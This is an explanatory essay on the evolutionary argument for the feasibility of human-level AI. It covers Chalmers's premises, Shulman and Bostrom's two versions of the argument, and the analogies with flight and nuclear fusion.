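# The evolutionary argument for the feasibility of human-level AI

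## What the argument says and where it came from

The evolutionary argument for the feasibility of human-level artificial intelligence starts from the fact that natural selection produced human intelligence without planning ahead or aiming at a brain. Human engineers can plan, and they know what they are trying to build, so they can probably produce human-level intelligence too, and in much less time than evolution took.

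The argument is attractive because it starts from something that has already happened. Evolution, a physical process, turned mindless matter into people who do mathematics. Forecasts about future technology normally rely on a trend or a theory, either of which may fail. The disputes are about how much we can infer from what evolution did.

### The argument in premises

The version that most later writers discuss comes from a philosopher of mind. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave it two premises and a conclusion, which run roughly as follows:

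1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If it did, then we can produce AI (before long).
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI (before long).

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean artificial intelligence of human level or greater. He defends premise 2 in only a few lines, arguing that evolution needed no prior intelligence or forethought. If an unintelligent process could produce human-level intelligence, then in principle people should be able to do it much faster by thinking.

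Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries, a loose limit he chose because many enthusiasts were predicting decades. Prinz (2013), commenting on the paper, concluded that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human level, would not come in the lifetime of anyone now alive unless we find ways to extend life dramatically. This treats an upper limit as a prediction, when arrival after thirty years would also be "within centuries" and Chalmers's own odds favoured the present century.

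Chalmers uses the qualifier "absent defeaters" to move from the claim that human-level AI can be built to the claim that it will be. He assumes that someone who has a capacity, enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances will use it. A defeater is whatever prevents that. For example, a nuclear war might set technology back a long way, or people might decide that such machines are a bad idea and stop the research. He doesn't count every possible obstacle as a defeater, because "AI will come unless something prevents it" would be close to trivial. But he admits that the boundary is blurry and that a shortage of resources could fall on either side of it. If the only workable route to AI needed more computing power than anyone will ever own, treating that as a defeater would leave the conclusion true even though no AI ever appeared, while treating it as a lack of capacity would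 make premise 2 false. The second reading seems fairer, because under the first an obstacle that rules out AI altogether wouldn't count against the argument.

Chalmers also lists ways to resist the argument. One could deny that evolution produced intelligence at all, or say that it did so only with help from a superior intelligence, through some other nonmechanical process, through a history too complex for us ever to duplicate, or by enormous luck. To sort these objections, he adds "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. Premise 1 becomes the claim that evolution produced human-level intelligence in this way, and premise 2 starts from the same claim.

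The insertion moves most of the doubts from premise 2 to premise 1. In the original wording, a person who thought that evolution had been extraordinarily lucky could accept premise 1, which is textbook biology, and doubt premise 2. In the revised wording, that person has to reject premise 1, because extraordinary luck counts as a kind of miracle. This makes the structure clearer, as Chalmers intended, but premise 1 is no longer just textbook biology. Fossils and genomes show that we evolved, but they are less direct evidence of how likely that was. Chalmers calls the revised premise plausible without elaborating.

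Unlike the other worries, the worry about a complex history still applies to premise 2 after premise 1 is revised, because a history can be enormously complex without containing a miracle. Someone who thinks engineers could never reproduce the relevant parts of that history can accept the revised premise 1 and still reject premise 2. Chalmers claims only a prima facie case, which seems about right for an argument of this length.

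Two years later, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) analyzed the argument in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* and gave it a more cautious conclusion, that we can *probably* produce human-level AI before long. This conclusion is only about what we are able to do, so it needs no clause about defeaters.

### What the argument was for

Chalmers's paper is mainly about the intelligence explosion, an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. A machine better than humans at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a machine better than itself, which could do the same in turn. Chalmers divided the case for this into three premises. The equivalence premise is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as humans. The extension premise is that AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will follow soon afterwards. The amplification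 premise is that soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The evolutionary argument supports only the equivalence premise, which the emulation argument also supports. According to the emulation argument, the brain is a machine, we will be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves, and the simulation would be an AI. This requires a neuroscience that can map and copy a brain, whereas the evolutionary argument requires no knowledge of how brains work, only the observation that a process without understanding produced one. Both arguments would be undermined if minds depended on something nonmechanical that nobody could reproduce.

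Neither argument shows how AI will first be built. Chalmers mentions brain emulation, artificial evolution, machine learning and direct programming, and he doubts only the last. His next step, the extension premise, would look easier to defend if AI came from artificial evolution or machine learning, because programmers can improve those methods and run them for longer. Past a certain point, improving an emulation only makes it a more faithful copy of the same brain. Chalmers also cautions that, as of 2010, every route had proved surprisingly difficult and the pioneers of each had made optimistic predictions that failed.

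### The terms

Natural selection is a kind of search that nobody conducts. Organisms vary, some variants leave more offspring than others, and the offspring inherit the differences, so over many generations designs that work become common in the population. The search is blind in that mutations occur whether or not they would help, and no plan exists in advance for the eye or the brain that eventually results.

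A genetic algorithm is a computer program that deliberately uses the same procedure. Suppose a programmer wants software to steer a simulated robot through a maze. She generates a thousand random controllers, runs each one, and scores it by how far the robot gets. She discards the worst, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats this for thousands of generations. The scoring test is called the fitness function. Its closest equivalent in nature is survival and reproduction, which favour intelligence only where its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

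Shulman and Bostrom point out that evaluating the fitness function usually takes most of the computation in a genetic algorithm. A test for intelligence would take more computation than most fitness functions, because it would plausibly have to simulate each candidate's brain as it develops, learns and thinks. Computer scientists measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. The rate is often written "FLOPS" in the literature, which makes the two easy to confuse. Japan's K computer, the most powerful in the world when Shulman and Bostrom wrote, ran at about 10^16 FLOP/s, or a little under 10^21 FLOP per day.

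The two central papers define human-level AI differently. Chalmers defines it as a system at least as intelligent as an average human. He assumes for the sake of argument that intelligence can be placed on a single scale, and he judges it entirely by behaviour, so a system with the right outputs qualifies whether or not it is conscious. Shulman and Bostrom define it as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. They expected its abilities to be uneven, since software was already superhuman in many fields in 2012, and they thought only a close emulation of a human brain was likely to be at the human level in every field.

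Suppose a system proves theorems better than any mathematician but cannot manage a week's shopping for a family. If ability is measured on a single scale, its strengths might make up for its weaknesses and place it above the average human. It would not meet the stricter definition until someone had fixed nearly all of those weaknesses. People using different definitions could therefore disagree about whether the same machine had made the argument's conclusion true. The stricter definition is also much closer to Chalmers's second step, because a system with hardly any weaknesses and all the strengths computers already have would probably be well above the average human when it first qualified.

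The stricter definition suits the evolutionary argument better. Evolution produced a creature that can learn chess, raise children and find its way home, so the precedent is for all these abilities in one creature. A system that was brilliant in a single field would be remarkable, but it would not yet match what evolution produced.

### From Turing to Bostrom

Alan Turing compared evolution with engineering near the end of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which proposed the imitation game as a test for thinking machines. Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty people, working steadily for fifty years, might write a program able to play the game "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He proposed a quicker method, which was to build a machine with the mind of a child and then educate it. Nobody could expect to get the child machine right at the first attempt, so the experimenter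 would teach one, see how well it learned, and try another.

Turing explicitly compared the process to evolution. The structure of the machine corresponds to the hereditary material, changes in the machine to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped that the experimenter would be faster than evolution, since "the survival of the fittest is a slow method for measuring advantages." An experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a mutation that will fix it, without waiting for one to occur by chance.

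The same idea underlies Chalmers's premise 2. But Turing brought up evolution as a method to improve on, and did not offer its success as evidence that thinking machines are possible. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford, turned the comparison into an argument for feasibility. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) noted that vertebrates and molluscs diverged very early in the history of animals, yet both lines include species he considered intelligent. One of his examples was an octopus that, after long frustration, pulled the cork from a submerged fishbowl and ate the lobster inside. He suggested that if intelligence had arisen independently more than once, it need not be as difficult to construct as people sometimes assume.

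Moravec then compared machine intelligence to flight, a comparison that has stayed with the argument ever since. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and engineers far surpassed them within a few decades of the first successes. Moravec thought evolved intelligence should give us the same confidence that machines can be intelligent. His second lesson from flight was that even a shingle will fly with enough power for its weight, but that flying is extremely difficult without it. He estimated that the computers of 1976 were about a million times too weak to match a human nervous system, and he believed electronics could close the gap in ten years.

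Unsigned notes on the essay, dated seventeen days later, survive in the computer directory of the AI pioneer John McCarthy. The notes, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), share the essay's general optimism but reject much of its reasoning. The commenter objected that even a billion times more processing power would not guarantee human-level intelligence if the ideas of the day were inadequate, and added that evolution had apparently spent most of its two billion years on the lower forms of life. Moravec had argued for neural nets partly on the grounds that animals have them, and the commenter replied that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". This was meant as a criticism, but it also helps the evolutionary argument, since it gives designers options that natural selection never had.

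*Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec 1976), which survives in a 1978 version, makes the same argument with two changes. In the earlier essay Moravec had promised success "in short order", but now he expected it to take about as long as other technological accomplishments had. He also added a general principle. If our technology cannot build a device because the design is too difficult, we should not expect to find that device in nature. Conversely, if we do find something in nature, then designing an equally good one "is not an impossibly difficult task". The first half was plainly false of the technology of 1978, when nobody could build a bacterium even though bacteria exist in nature. The principle makes sense only as a claim about what engineers can do eventually, so it doesn't predict when they will succeed.

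Moravec based his dates on his estimates of hardware, and the dates changed over time. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines to have the necessary computing power in the 2020s. The comparison with flight has lasted longer than the ten-year estimate. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* playfully imagines doubts that one could have raised about aeroplanes. One is that evolution needed billions of generations to make a bird, so engineers might have to evolve their aircraft too, adjusting the blueprints after each generation of crashes.

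In 2008, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, considered how much computation it would take to repeat evolution. According to Shulman and Bostrom, he thought the computation available to evolution as a whole was far beyond our reach, but that engineers would not have to repeat all of it. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, and what evolved before them may matter little to someone who already has a computer. Legg also noted that natural selection never selected for intelligence alone, whereas an engineer could.

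In 2010, Chalmers put the reasoning into premises that an opponent could deny one at a time. Carl Shulman, whom he thanks for comments on the paper, then published the most thorough examination of the argument with Nick Bostrom in the same journal. Shulman and Bostrom separated an argument about how hard it is to design intelligence by any method from an argument about rerunning evolution on computers. They also raised a difficulty that they thought earlier writers had missed. Every evolved civilisation will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet, however many other planets never did, so our existence is weaker evidence about the odds than it seems. Bostrom included much of this analysis in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

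If human-level intelligence appears on only a tiny fraction of the planets that have life, its appearance on Earth gives engineers little reason to think they can build it. Even if it appears on most of them, repeating evolution's search on computers might take more computing power than anyone could obtain. Whether engineers would have to repeat that search depends on how much better they are than natural selection at finding a design for a mind, and their record with aircraft may be a poor guide to that. Even someone satisfied on all these points could not say whether the work will take ten years or three hundred.

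## Two versions of the argument, and what an existence proof proves

Chalmers's second premise goes in a single step from what evolution did to what engineers can do. Shulman and Bostrom distinguished two arguments that each break that step into parts. One is about how hard intelligence is to design, and the other is about rerunning evolution. Either argument could succeed even if the other fails.

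### The two versions

The argument from problem difficulty, slightly shortened, goes like this:

- (1′) Evolution produced human intelligence.
- (2′) If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
- (3′) If producing human intelligence is non-hard for evolutionary processes, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
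- (4′) If building it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.
- (5′) So engineers will build human-level machine intelligence before long.

An outcome is non-hard if evolution reaches it reliably on planets like ours, without extraordinary luck, even if it takes four billion years. An outcome that takes only a million years is still hard if it happens on just one planet in a trillion.

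In this argument, design is a search through all possible programs, a few of which would think as well as a person if we ran them on hardware we could afford. We can picture the programs as a landscape in which better ones stand higher. If the ground slopes gently up towards intelligence, a blind climber who only steps uphill will get there, and an engineer probably can too. If the intelligent programs are isolated pillars on a flat plain, the climber can only find one by accident. Nobody knows the shape of this landscape, but the argument is that evolution's success is evidence that it slopes.

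The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps premises 1′ and 2′ and then continues differently:

- (3″) Before long, our computers will be fast enough for genetic algorithms to repeat, on a human timescale, all the relevant optimization that natural selection did in our past (for any evolutionary process that was non-hard).
- (4″) So before long we will be able to use genetic algorithms to match some of evolution's results, including human-level intelligence.

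"Optimization" here means the work of trying variants and keeping the better ones. Premise 3″ is about computing power, so we can test it by estimating how many operations a rerun of evolution would take and how many our machines will be able to perform. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a straightforward rerun was far out of reach and that nobody could say how much computation a cleverer one would save. Anyone defending the conclusion therefore has to rely on 3′ and 4′. Shulman and Bostrom thought these premises might be easier to support intuitively, but they are harder to test because there is no standard unit of difficulty.

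Both arguments need premise 2′, but they weaken in different ways if it is false. If only one suitable planet in a million ever produces human-level intelligence, a programmer rerunning evolution should expect to simulate about a million planets before succeeding, which increases the computation required a millionfold. The argument from problem difficulty doesn't involve rerunning evolution, so it loses its evidence instead, because we can infer very little about how hard the design problem is from a lucky accident.

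The conclusions differ too. The argument from evolutionary algorithms concludes that we will be *able* to produce human-level AI, while the argument from problem difficulty concludes that engineers *will* produce it. Premise 4′ therefore has to assume that people will still want human-level AI and that no disaster will stop them. Chalmers handles these conditions with his clause about defeaters. The word "probably" in 4′ should also carry over to 5′, although Shulman and Bostrom leave it out.

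By giving luck a premise of its own, Shulman and Bostrom keep 1′ as plain biology, which Chalmers's revised first premise was not.

Separating the two arguments also helps with a complaint in a 2009 post on the blog Rationally Speaking, which accused Chalmers of mixing up natural selection, artificial selection and simulated evolution in a talk. The argument from problem difficulty uses natural selection only as evidence, so nobody needs to simulate anything. In the argument from evolutionary algorithms, simulated evolution is the method of construction. It resembles dog breeding more than natural selection, because the programmer chooses which trait to reward.

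### Four things "evolution did it" might show

People who cite evolution in support of AI may mean that human-level intelligence is physically possible, that a blind process can reach it, that a blind process can do so with one planet's resources, or that we can reach it soon.

A single working human brain shows that human-level intelligence is physically possible, assuming that brains are physical systems. This argument would hold even if humans had not evolved.

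To show that a blind process can produce intelligence, we need premise 1′ and Chalmers's word "mechanically", which excludes guidance. Even if our evolution was very unlikely, it happened, and one case is enough to show that a process without foresight can produce intelligence.

Evolution produced us on a single planet, so one planet's resources were enough once. An engineer can't infer from this what to expect from a second attempt with the same resources, just as a man who wins the lottery with his only ticket can't infer that one ticket is usually enough to win. To conclude that one planet is normally enough, we need premise 2′.

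The claim that we can reach human-level intelligence soon requires everything above, plus either 3″ or 3′ with some assurance about what "not extremely difficult" means in years. Premises 1′ and 2′ describe a process that took billions of years and include no timeline for human engineering, so one could accept both and still expect engineers to need a thousand years.

It's easy to defend one of these claims and then treat another as proven. Someone who says that no machine could ever think is denying physical possibility, and pointing to the brain is a fair reply, at least if the brain is a machine. But it doesn't answer someone who thinks human-level AI is possible but several centuries away.

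### Copying a brain and finding one

Chalmers's emulation argument also starts from physical possibility. He reasons that we can in principle simulate the smallest physical processes as closely as we like, and therefore any machine made of them, including a brain. Like the evolutionary argument, this doesn't by itself show that we will be able to do it before long. For that, he relies on the general progress of science.

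The emulation argument does not depend on the brain's history. Suppose evolution produces a human-level brain on only one planet in a trillion trillion. Premise 2′ is then false, and both of Shulman and Bostrom's arguments fail. The emulation argument is unaffected, because we live on one of those planets and have billions of brains to copy.

An engineer who isn't copying a brain has to find a design. A working brain shows that at least one design exists, and its evolutionary history is evidence about the search that found it, including where the search started, how long it took and how little understanding it required. The emulation argument gives no reason to expect many designs that are easy to find, but if evolution's search was not hard, there may be many, including some that are nothing like a brain.

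The evolutionary argument is more informative because it makes a claim about the search, but that also exposes it to more objections. The objections to emulation that Chalmers lists concern the nature of brains and minds. J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, to argue that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose denied that any computational machine could emulate human thought. John Searle and Ned Block held that even a perfect emulation might have no mind. Chalmers answers that an artificial system needn't be an ordinary computer, and he defines intelligence by behaviour, so his argument doesn't depend on whether the system has a mind.

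A critic of the evolutionary argument can raise several of these objections and others that have nothing to do with minds. Biologists can dispute how repeatable evolution is, statisticians can point out that we have a sample of one planet, and engineers can doubt that their methods suit this kind of problem.

### Birds and stars

In mathematics, an existence proof shows that a solution exists without necessarily showing how to find it. Other technologies had existence proofs in nature, and we can check how those technologies developed.

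People argued about what birds prove long before anyone built an aeroplane. In 1853 a writer in Scientific American proposed measuring a bird's power relative to its weight, reasoning that a machine with a lower ratio would fall. As far as the writer knew, nobody had measured it. *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?*, a later article in the magazine, concluded that human flight would remain "theoretically practicable, but practically impracticable" until someone found a material as light and strong as a goose quill.

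The astronomer Simon Newcomb made the objection in October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew. "The example of the bird does not prove that man can fly," he wrote in an article that a member of the mailing list Phys-L (1999) later copied out. A bird carries only itself, but a flying machine also has to lift a pilot, and Newcomb thought the extra 150 pounds might be an insurmountable obstacle.

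Newcomb's logic was sound, even though this makes him look foolish. Birds show that something with a bird's weight and muscles can fly, but he was asking about something much heavier. He also didn't think human flight was impossible. In the same article, as quoted by Today in Science History, he thought it quite likely that the twentieth century would reveal natural forces able to carry people between continents much faster than a bird.

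His mistake seems to have been about engines. The Phys-L member recalled an analysis that mainly blamed Newcomb's failure to foresee how much power petrol engines would produce for their weight. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay on birds and planes supports this with a graph showing that engines' power-to-weight ratio rose over the decades and reached that of bird muscle at about the time powered flight arrived. The researcher couldn't find figures for many early engines, and for steam engines often had to use the weight of the entire locomotive. Still, the writer of 1853 appears to have identified the right quantity half a century before powered flight.

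Engineers also ignored most of what birds do. Aeroplanes don't flap their wings, they need a prepared surface to take off from, and they use energy much less efficiently than birds. Engineers still haven't built a machine that matches a bird in every respect. The essay presents flight as only weak evidence about AI, and calls for a wider study of cases in which people tried to build something that nature already had. That caution is right, since people remember flight partly because it succeeded.

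Nuclear fusion has gone much less well. Every star runs on it, so nobody doubts that it is possible, and engineers reproduced the reaction in the hydrogen bomb in 1952. A power station has proved far harder to build, although governments began trying in the early 1950s (Grout, *Fusion Energy*). The record for machines that hold their fuel with magnets dates from 1997, when the JET experiment in Britain produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating for about 0.15 seconds. The ratio of fusion power to heating was 0.67, and a commercial plant would need about 40.

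Shankland (2026) writes in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* that only one machine, which uses lasers, has so far released more fusion energy than went into its fuel. Shankland was writing for Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which expects its own magnetic machine to be next. But no experiment has produced more electricity than it consumed, according to Antena 3's *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă*, a Romanian summary of reporting by the *Financial Times* in September 2026.

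The promised dates vary widely. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) reports that the start-up Helion says it plans to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028. Alain Becoulet, chief scientist of the international ITER project in France, told the *Financial Times* that no fusion plant would be connected to the grid within five to ten years. WKMS's *Fusion power inches closer as Tennessee issues nation’s first license* (2026) reports that Tennessee has just issued the first state licence for a fusion power plant, to a company aiming for 2034. ITER began as a collaboration in the 1980s and now expects energy-producing reactions in 2039.

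Stars are a poor guide to fusion power stations. A star is so heavy that its own gravity compresses its fuel. Engineers can't reproduce that, so a reactor's fuel must reach about 150 million °C, roughly ten times the temperature at the centre of the Sun. Stars also don't have to generate electricity at a competitive price. These differences between the natural example and the engineering goal are much larger than the one in Newcomb's case, which was the weight of a pilot.

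Stars also differ from brains in that no search was needed to design them, which makes fusion less damaging to the evolutionary argument than it first appears. A large enough cloud of hydrogen collapses under its own weight and starts to fuse. Stars therefore show only that fusion is physically possible, and seventy years without a fusion power station count against inferring directly from the existence of brains that AI is coming soon. Birds are a closer comparison because, like brains, they came from a blind search through possible designs.

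Human intelligence looks more like flight than fusion in some respects. A brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, so it doesn't depend on anything as unobtainable as the mass that makes fusion possible in a star. The goal also matches the example, since human-level AI is by definition a machine that can do what people already do. It is less clear that we know which quantity to increase. For flight it was power for a given weight. Moravec thought that for intelligence it was computing power, but Chalmers wrote in 2010 that the main bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. If he was right, better hardware alone would not have been enough.

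### Two ways for premise 3′ to go wrong

Premise 3′ links what evolution did to what engineers can do, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that it is easy to defend badly. If the reason for believing 3′ is that researchers will work out how to build human-level AI, the argument assumes its conclusion. For example, someone might defend 3′ by saying that AI researchers are clever and will keep finding new tricks, which may be true, but nothing about evolution supports it.

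The wording makes this mistake easier. If "not extremely difficult" means "the sort of thing engineers manage before long", premise 4′ is true by definition. Premise 3′ then becomes the claim that if evolution could do it reliably, engineers will do it soon, which is nearly the whole conclusion.

A better defence would find some feature of the problem that helps both evolution and engineers. Moravec suggested one in the 1970s. Suppose a device has twelve parts, with ten options for each. Trying every combination takes a trillion tests. If the designer can perfect four subassemblies of three parts each, the total falls to 4,000 tests, plus some work to fit them together. Moravec thought evolution was under the same pressure as engineers to build in stages. This is a reason for 3′ that doesn't presuppose success in AI, though it leaves open whether engineers would recognise the right subassemblies.

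Too much confidence in engineers, by contrast, makes the appeal to evolution unnecessary, or "otiose" in Shulman and Bostrom's word. If engineers can soon solve even problems that are extremely hard for blind search, we should expect human-level AI whether or not intelligence was hard to evolve.

Let *p* be the probability that engineers succeed if intelligence was non-hard to evolve, and *q* the probability that they succeed if it was hard. When we become more confident that it was non-hard, our confidence in the engineers rises by that increase multiplied by (*p* − *q*). With invented values of *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, new fossils that raise the probability of non-hard evolution from 50% to 90% would raise the probability that engineers succeed from 50% to 74%. For an optimist who also sets *p* at 0.8 but sets *q* at 0.78, the same fossils would raise it from 79% to 79.8%. For a pessimist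 who sets both at 0.05, it would stay at 5%.

So the argument from problem difficulty should persuade people who think engineers can probably solve problems that were manageable for evolution but would struggle with those that were nearly impossible for it. That view seems sensible, but it needs separate evidence about what engineers can do.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms can rely on the same assumption, even though 3″ mentions only computing power. Shulman and Bostrom found that 3″ depends on how much computation a clever programmer could save compared with natural selection, perhaps by a factor of as much as 10³⁰. Anyone who takes it on faith that programmers can achieve the necessary savings is making that assumption.

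## What natural selection actually produced

The claim that evolution produced human intelligence is mostly plain biology, but it leaves open whether anything besides ordinary physical causes took part. It's also vague about what "human intelligence" covers, since people have to learn some abilities, such as reading.

### Whether the process was mechanical

Chalmers's revised premise rules out any nonmechanical process, including supernatural help. He discusses such processes most fully in connection with brain emulation, where he considers the objection that the brain isn't a mechanical system, or that something nonmechanical helps to run it. Chalmers thinks this objection fits most naturally with a strong form of Cartesian dualism, on which some aspects of the mind, such as consciousness, are nonphysical but substantially affect the brain and behaviour.

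He is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for the form this objection needs. Even if consciousness helps to cause behaviour, he finds little reason to think an artificial system couldn't reproduce its role. He adds that we know too little about the brain and consciousness to consider the matter entirely settled.

These remarks are about how brains work now, whereas the evolutionary premise is also about how they arose. If a superior intelligence had steered a few crucial mutations a million years ago, brains could still be ordinary machines that we could copy. But our evolution would no longer be evidence of what a search without foresight can do. It would show that a designer can produce human intelligence, which is only mildly encouraging if the designer was far cleverer than we are.

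Strong dualism is a bigger threat to the argument, because on that view evolution may have produced only the body, with part of the mind coming from elsewhere. But human-level AI would be impossible only if engineers could neither emulate nor create the nonphysical part. If that part appears by some law of nature whenever a suitable brain develops, a suitable machine might acquire it too.

Biologists explain how nervous systems evolved without appealing to a guide, though a guide who altered one mutation in a billion would be hard to detect. Someone who believes in such a guide on religious grounds can consistently reject the premise. For everyone else, it seems safe to assume that evolution worked mechanically. Chalmers's remaining grounds for doubt are that evolution may have depended on extraordinary luck and that its history may be too complex to duplicate. Both are compatible with purely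 physical causes.

### Infants and adults

Biologically, parents pass on mainly a genome, which builds an infant brain that knows little but learns a great deal. In *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, Hannun (2021) separates the contributions of evolution and learning. He points out that a child needs only a few years to become far more general in its abilities than the best machines of the time, but the genome that allows this took nearly four billion years to evolve, longer by a factor of about a billion. He acknowledges the objection that a child's learning is "smart" and evolution is "dumb", so a year of one isn't comparable with a year of the other.

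Adults also depend on culture. Hardly anyone would invent long division on their own, let alone an alphabet. IQ scores have been rising by about three points per decade, a trend called the Flynn effect. Chalmers mentions it in his 2012 reply to commentators. Natural selection doesn't change a population that quickly, so whatever the tests measure must depend partly on people's surroundings.

According to Chalmers, one of those commentators, the economist Robin Hanson, observed that the intelligence of human communities has grown over the last 100,000 years by roughly the difference between a mouse and a human. There is no scale for checking this comparison. Still, people at the start of that period had brains about the same size as ours and left no mathematics.

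Chalmers sets the baseline for human intelligence at current human standards. The humans that natural selection directly produced are infants, who meet those standards only after perhaps twenty years among people who already do.

The argument is persuasive largely because evolution has no foresight, but people use foresight when they develop and pass on culture. Teachers plan lessons, and mathematicians set out to solve particular problems. A modern engineer's abilities therefore come from both evolution's blind search and a great deal of deliberate thought by other people. A defender can reply that evolution also produced the people who started the culture, and that nobody taught them. That seems right, and it means that human abilities arose without outside help. It also means that an engineer who wants to match a modern adult has to do more than match what natural selection produced.

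Evolution had to produce brains capable of starting a culture, which people then built up over many thousands of years. Because that culture already exists, an engineer who managed to build something like an infant could educate it straight away, as Turing proposed with his child machine, and could give it much of what people have written.

### 750 megabytes

We can put an upper limit on the size of the inherited design. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four chemical letters, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole sequence takes about 6 billion bits. That is 750 megabytes, slightly more than fits on a compact disc. Most of our cells carry two copies, one from each parent, but the copies are so similar that the second adds little information.

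The human genome's 750 megabytes cover the entire body. Much of the sequence is repetitive or has no known function, so the genome probably specifies much less than 750 megabytes of information, and only some of that concerns the brain.

An adult brain has about 86 billion neurons and about 100 trillion connections between them. Identifying one of those neurons takes about 37 bits, so a plain list of where every connection leads would take around 460 terabytes, roughly 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. The genome has to work more like a set of rules for growing a brain and letting experience adjust it. Hannun notes that all organisms use DNA in this indirect way, and that a complicated regulatory network determines which genes are active.

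People already write and maintain software larger than the human genome's 750 megabytes, so the innate design for a human mind isn't too big for engineers to handle. The genome's small size also suggests that a fairly compact learning system could acquire most of the detail from experience.

DNA does nothing without a living cell to read it, and an embryo's development also relies heavily on chemistry that the genome doesn't spell out. A gene gives the order of the building blocks in a protein, for example, but the laws of physics largely determine how the chain folds. A programmer would have to write a substitute for any of these processes that turned out to matter, so the equivalent program could be longer than the genome. It could also be much shorter, because it wouldn't need instructions for bodily functions such as digestion.

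We can also infer almost nothing from the 750 megabytes about how hard the design was to find. A safe's six-digit combination takes a few seconds to write down, but a thief may have to try a million possibilities to find it. A twelve-digit combination takes twice as long to write down and up to a million times as long to find. On the other hand, 750 megabytes of random letters would take no searching, because any sequence would do.

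The number of possible sequences as long as the human genome has about 1.8 billion digits, but this doesn't measure how hard it was to evolve intelligence, because natural selection never had to try them all. The difficulty depends on whether small genetic changes towards intelligence tend to improve fitness, and we can't infer that from the genome's length.

Genome length is not a reliable guide to an organism's complexity. An onion has about five times as much DNA as a person. Biologists call this mismatch the C-value paradox, and Hannun gives it as a reason not to measure complexity by genome size. He adds that counting genes has a similar problem.

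However, genomes describe bodies indirectly, which may have made the search easier. Hannun describes early research on evolving artificial neural networks, in which an indirect encoding solved harder problems than a direct one and did so much faster. This is plausibly because one change to a growth rule can alter thousands of connections together, so the search has fewer separate things to get right. Programmers can also use indirect encodings, but it is unknown whether these would help as much with a mind as they did with those networks.

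### Bodies, culture and understanding

In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published a symposium of 26 commentaries on Chalmers's paper. Chalmers counted about seven contributors as wholehearted sceptics. Three of them, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, the psychiatrist Chris Nunn and the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, feared that AI would leave out something crucial to human intelligence. Chalmers complained that they hadn't really engaged with his arguments. Their objections still matter to the evolutionary argument because they suggest that natural selection produced more than a program that happens to run on a brain.

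In *Introduction*, the symposium's guest editor, Awret (2012), summarises Heylighen's view of embodiment: the brain doesn't simply crunch symbols and is inseparable from its immediate environment. Heylighen therefore expected an AI confined to a virtual world to be much less capable. He also doubted that anyone could successfully simulate senses that evolution had refined over hundreds of millions of years.

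Nunn emphasised culture. According to Awret, Nunn thought that information depends on its context, which makes intelligence hard to define properly. Greenfield argued that the brain is non-computational and that consciousness is crucial for understanding, values and wisdom. She accepted that the philosophers' thought experiment of replacing neurons one at a time with artificial parts was logical, but considered it meaningless in practice.

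Chalmers answered that his argument doesn't require intelligence to be information-processing. If Greenfield prefers to talk about understanding, we can use that word instead. Evolution produced human-level understanding, so engineers can probably produce it too. This works as long as understanding arose mechanically, and a brain can be mechanical without being a computer. But if Greenfield were right about brains, engineers might have to build a new kind of device, and faster computers wouldn't necessarily bring them closer. If she means that real understanding requires consciousness, Chalmers can rely on his definition of intelligence by behaviour, but then they would be discussing different things.

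On bodies and culture, he replied that AI "can simply build them in". Engineers could put the system in a robot and surround it with other intelligent systems, or they could simulate a brain along with its physical and cultural environment. He conceded that this might take more resources than simulating a brain alone. He allowed an extra century for embodiment and interaction with the environment in his estimate of how long emulation might take, though he called his figures "seat-of-the-pants".

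This seems right as a defence of possibility. Evolution produced bodies as mechanically as it produced brains, so a mind's need for a body is no reason to think engineers can't make a mind. The word "simply" is harder to accept.

One difficulty is deciding what would count as a body. *Glamour muscles* (2023) argues that having a body, or moving it through space, isn't enough for embodiment in any useful sense. A living thing actively resists its own destruction and keeps adjusting how its body works and holds together. On this view, a walking robot might be less embodied than a program that can't move. Engineers might then not need to build legs, but they would need to build a system that maintains itself and has something at stake, which is a much more unusual requirement. This is a philosophical proposal about which kind of embodiment matters, and nobody has shown that human-level performance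 depends on it.

Time is a more practical problem. If each design had to spend twenty years in a robot body before engineers could tell how intelligent it was, one round of testing would take twenty years, even with a thousand robots to test a thousand designs at once. That is not much less than a human generation, and a thousand rounds would take 20,000 years. Chalmers expected engineers to be much faster than evolution, but under these conditions any large speedup would have to come from choosing better designs.

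Engineers could avoid some of this, because a simulated body can run faster than a real one and some bad designs will fail early. They can also copy what one machine has learned into another, which isn't possible with children. Any number of machines with the same design could then share one education, though a new design might still need its own.

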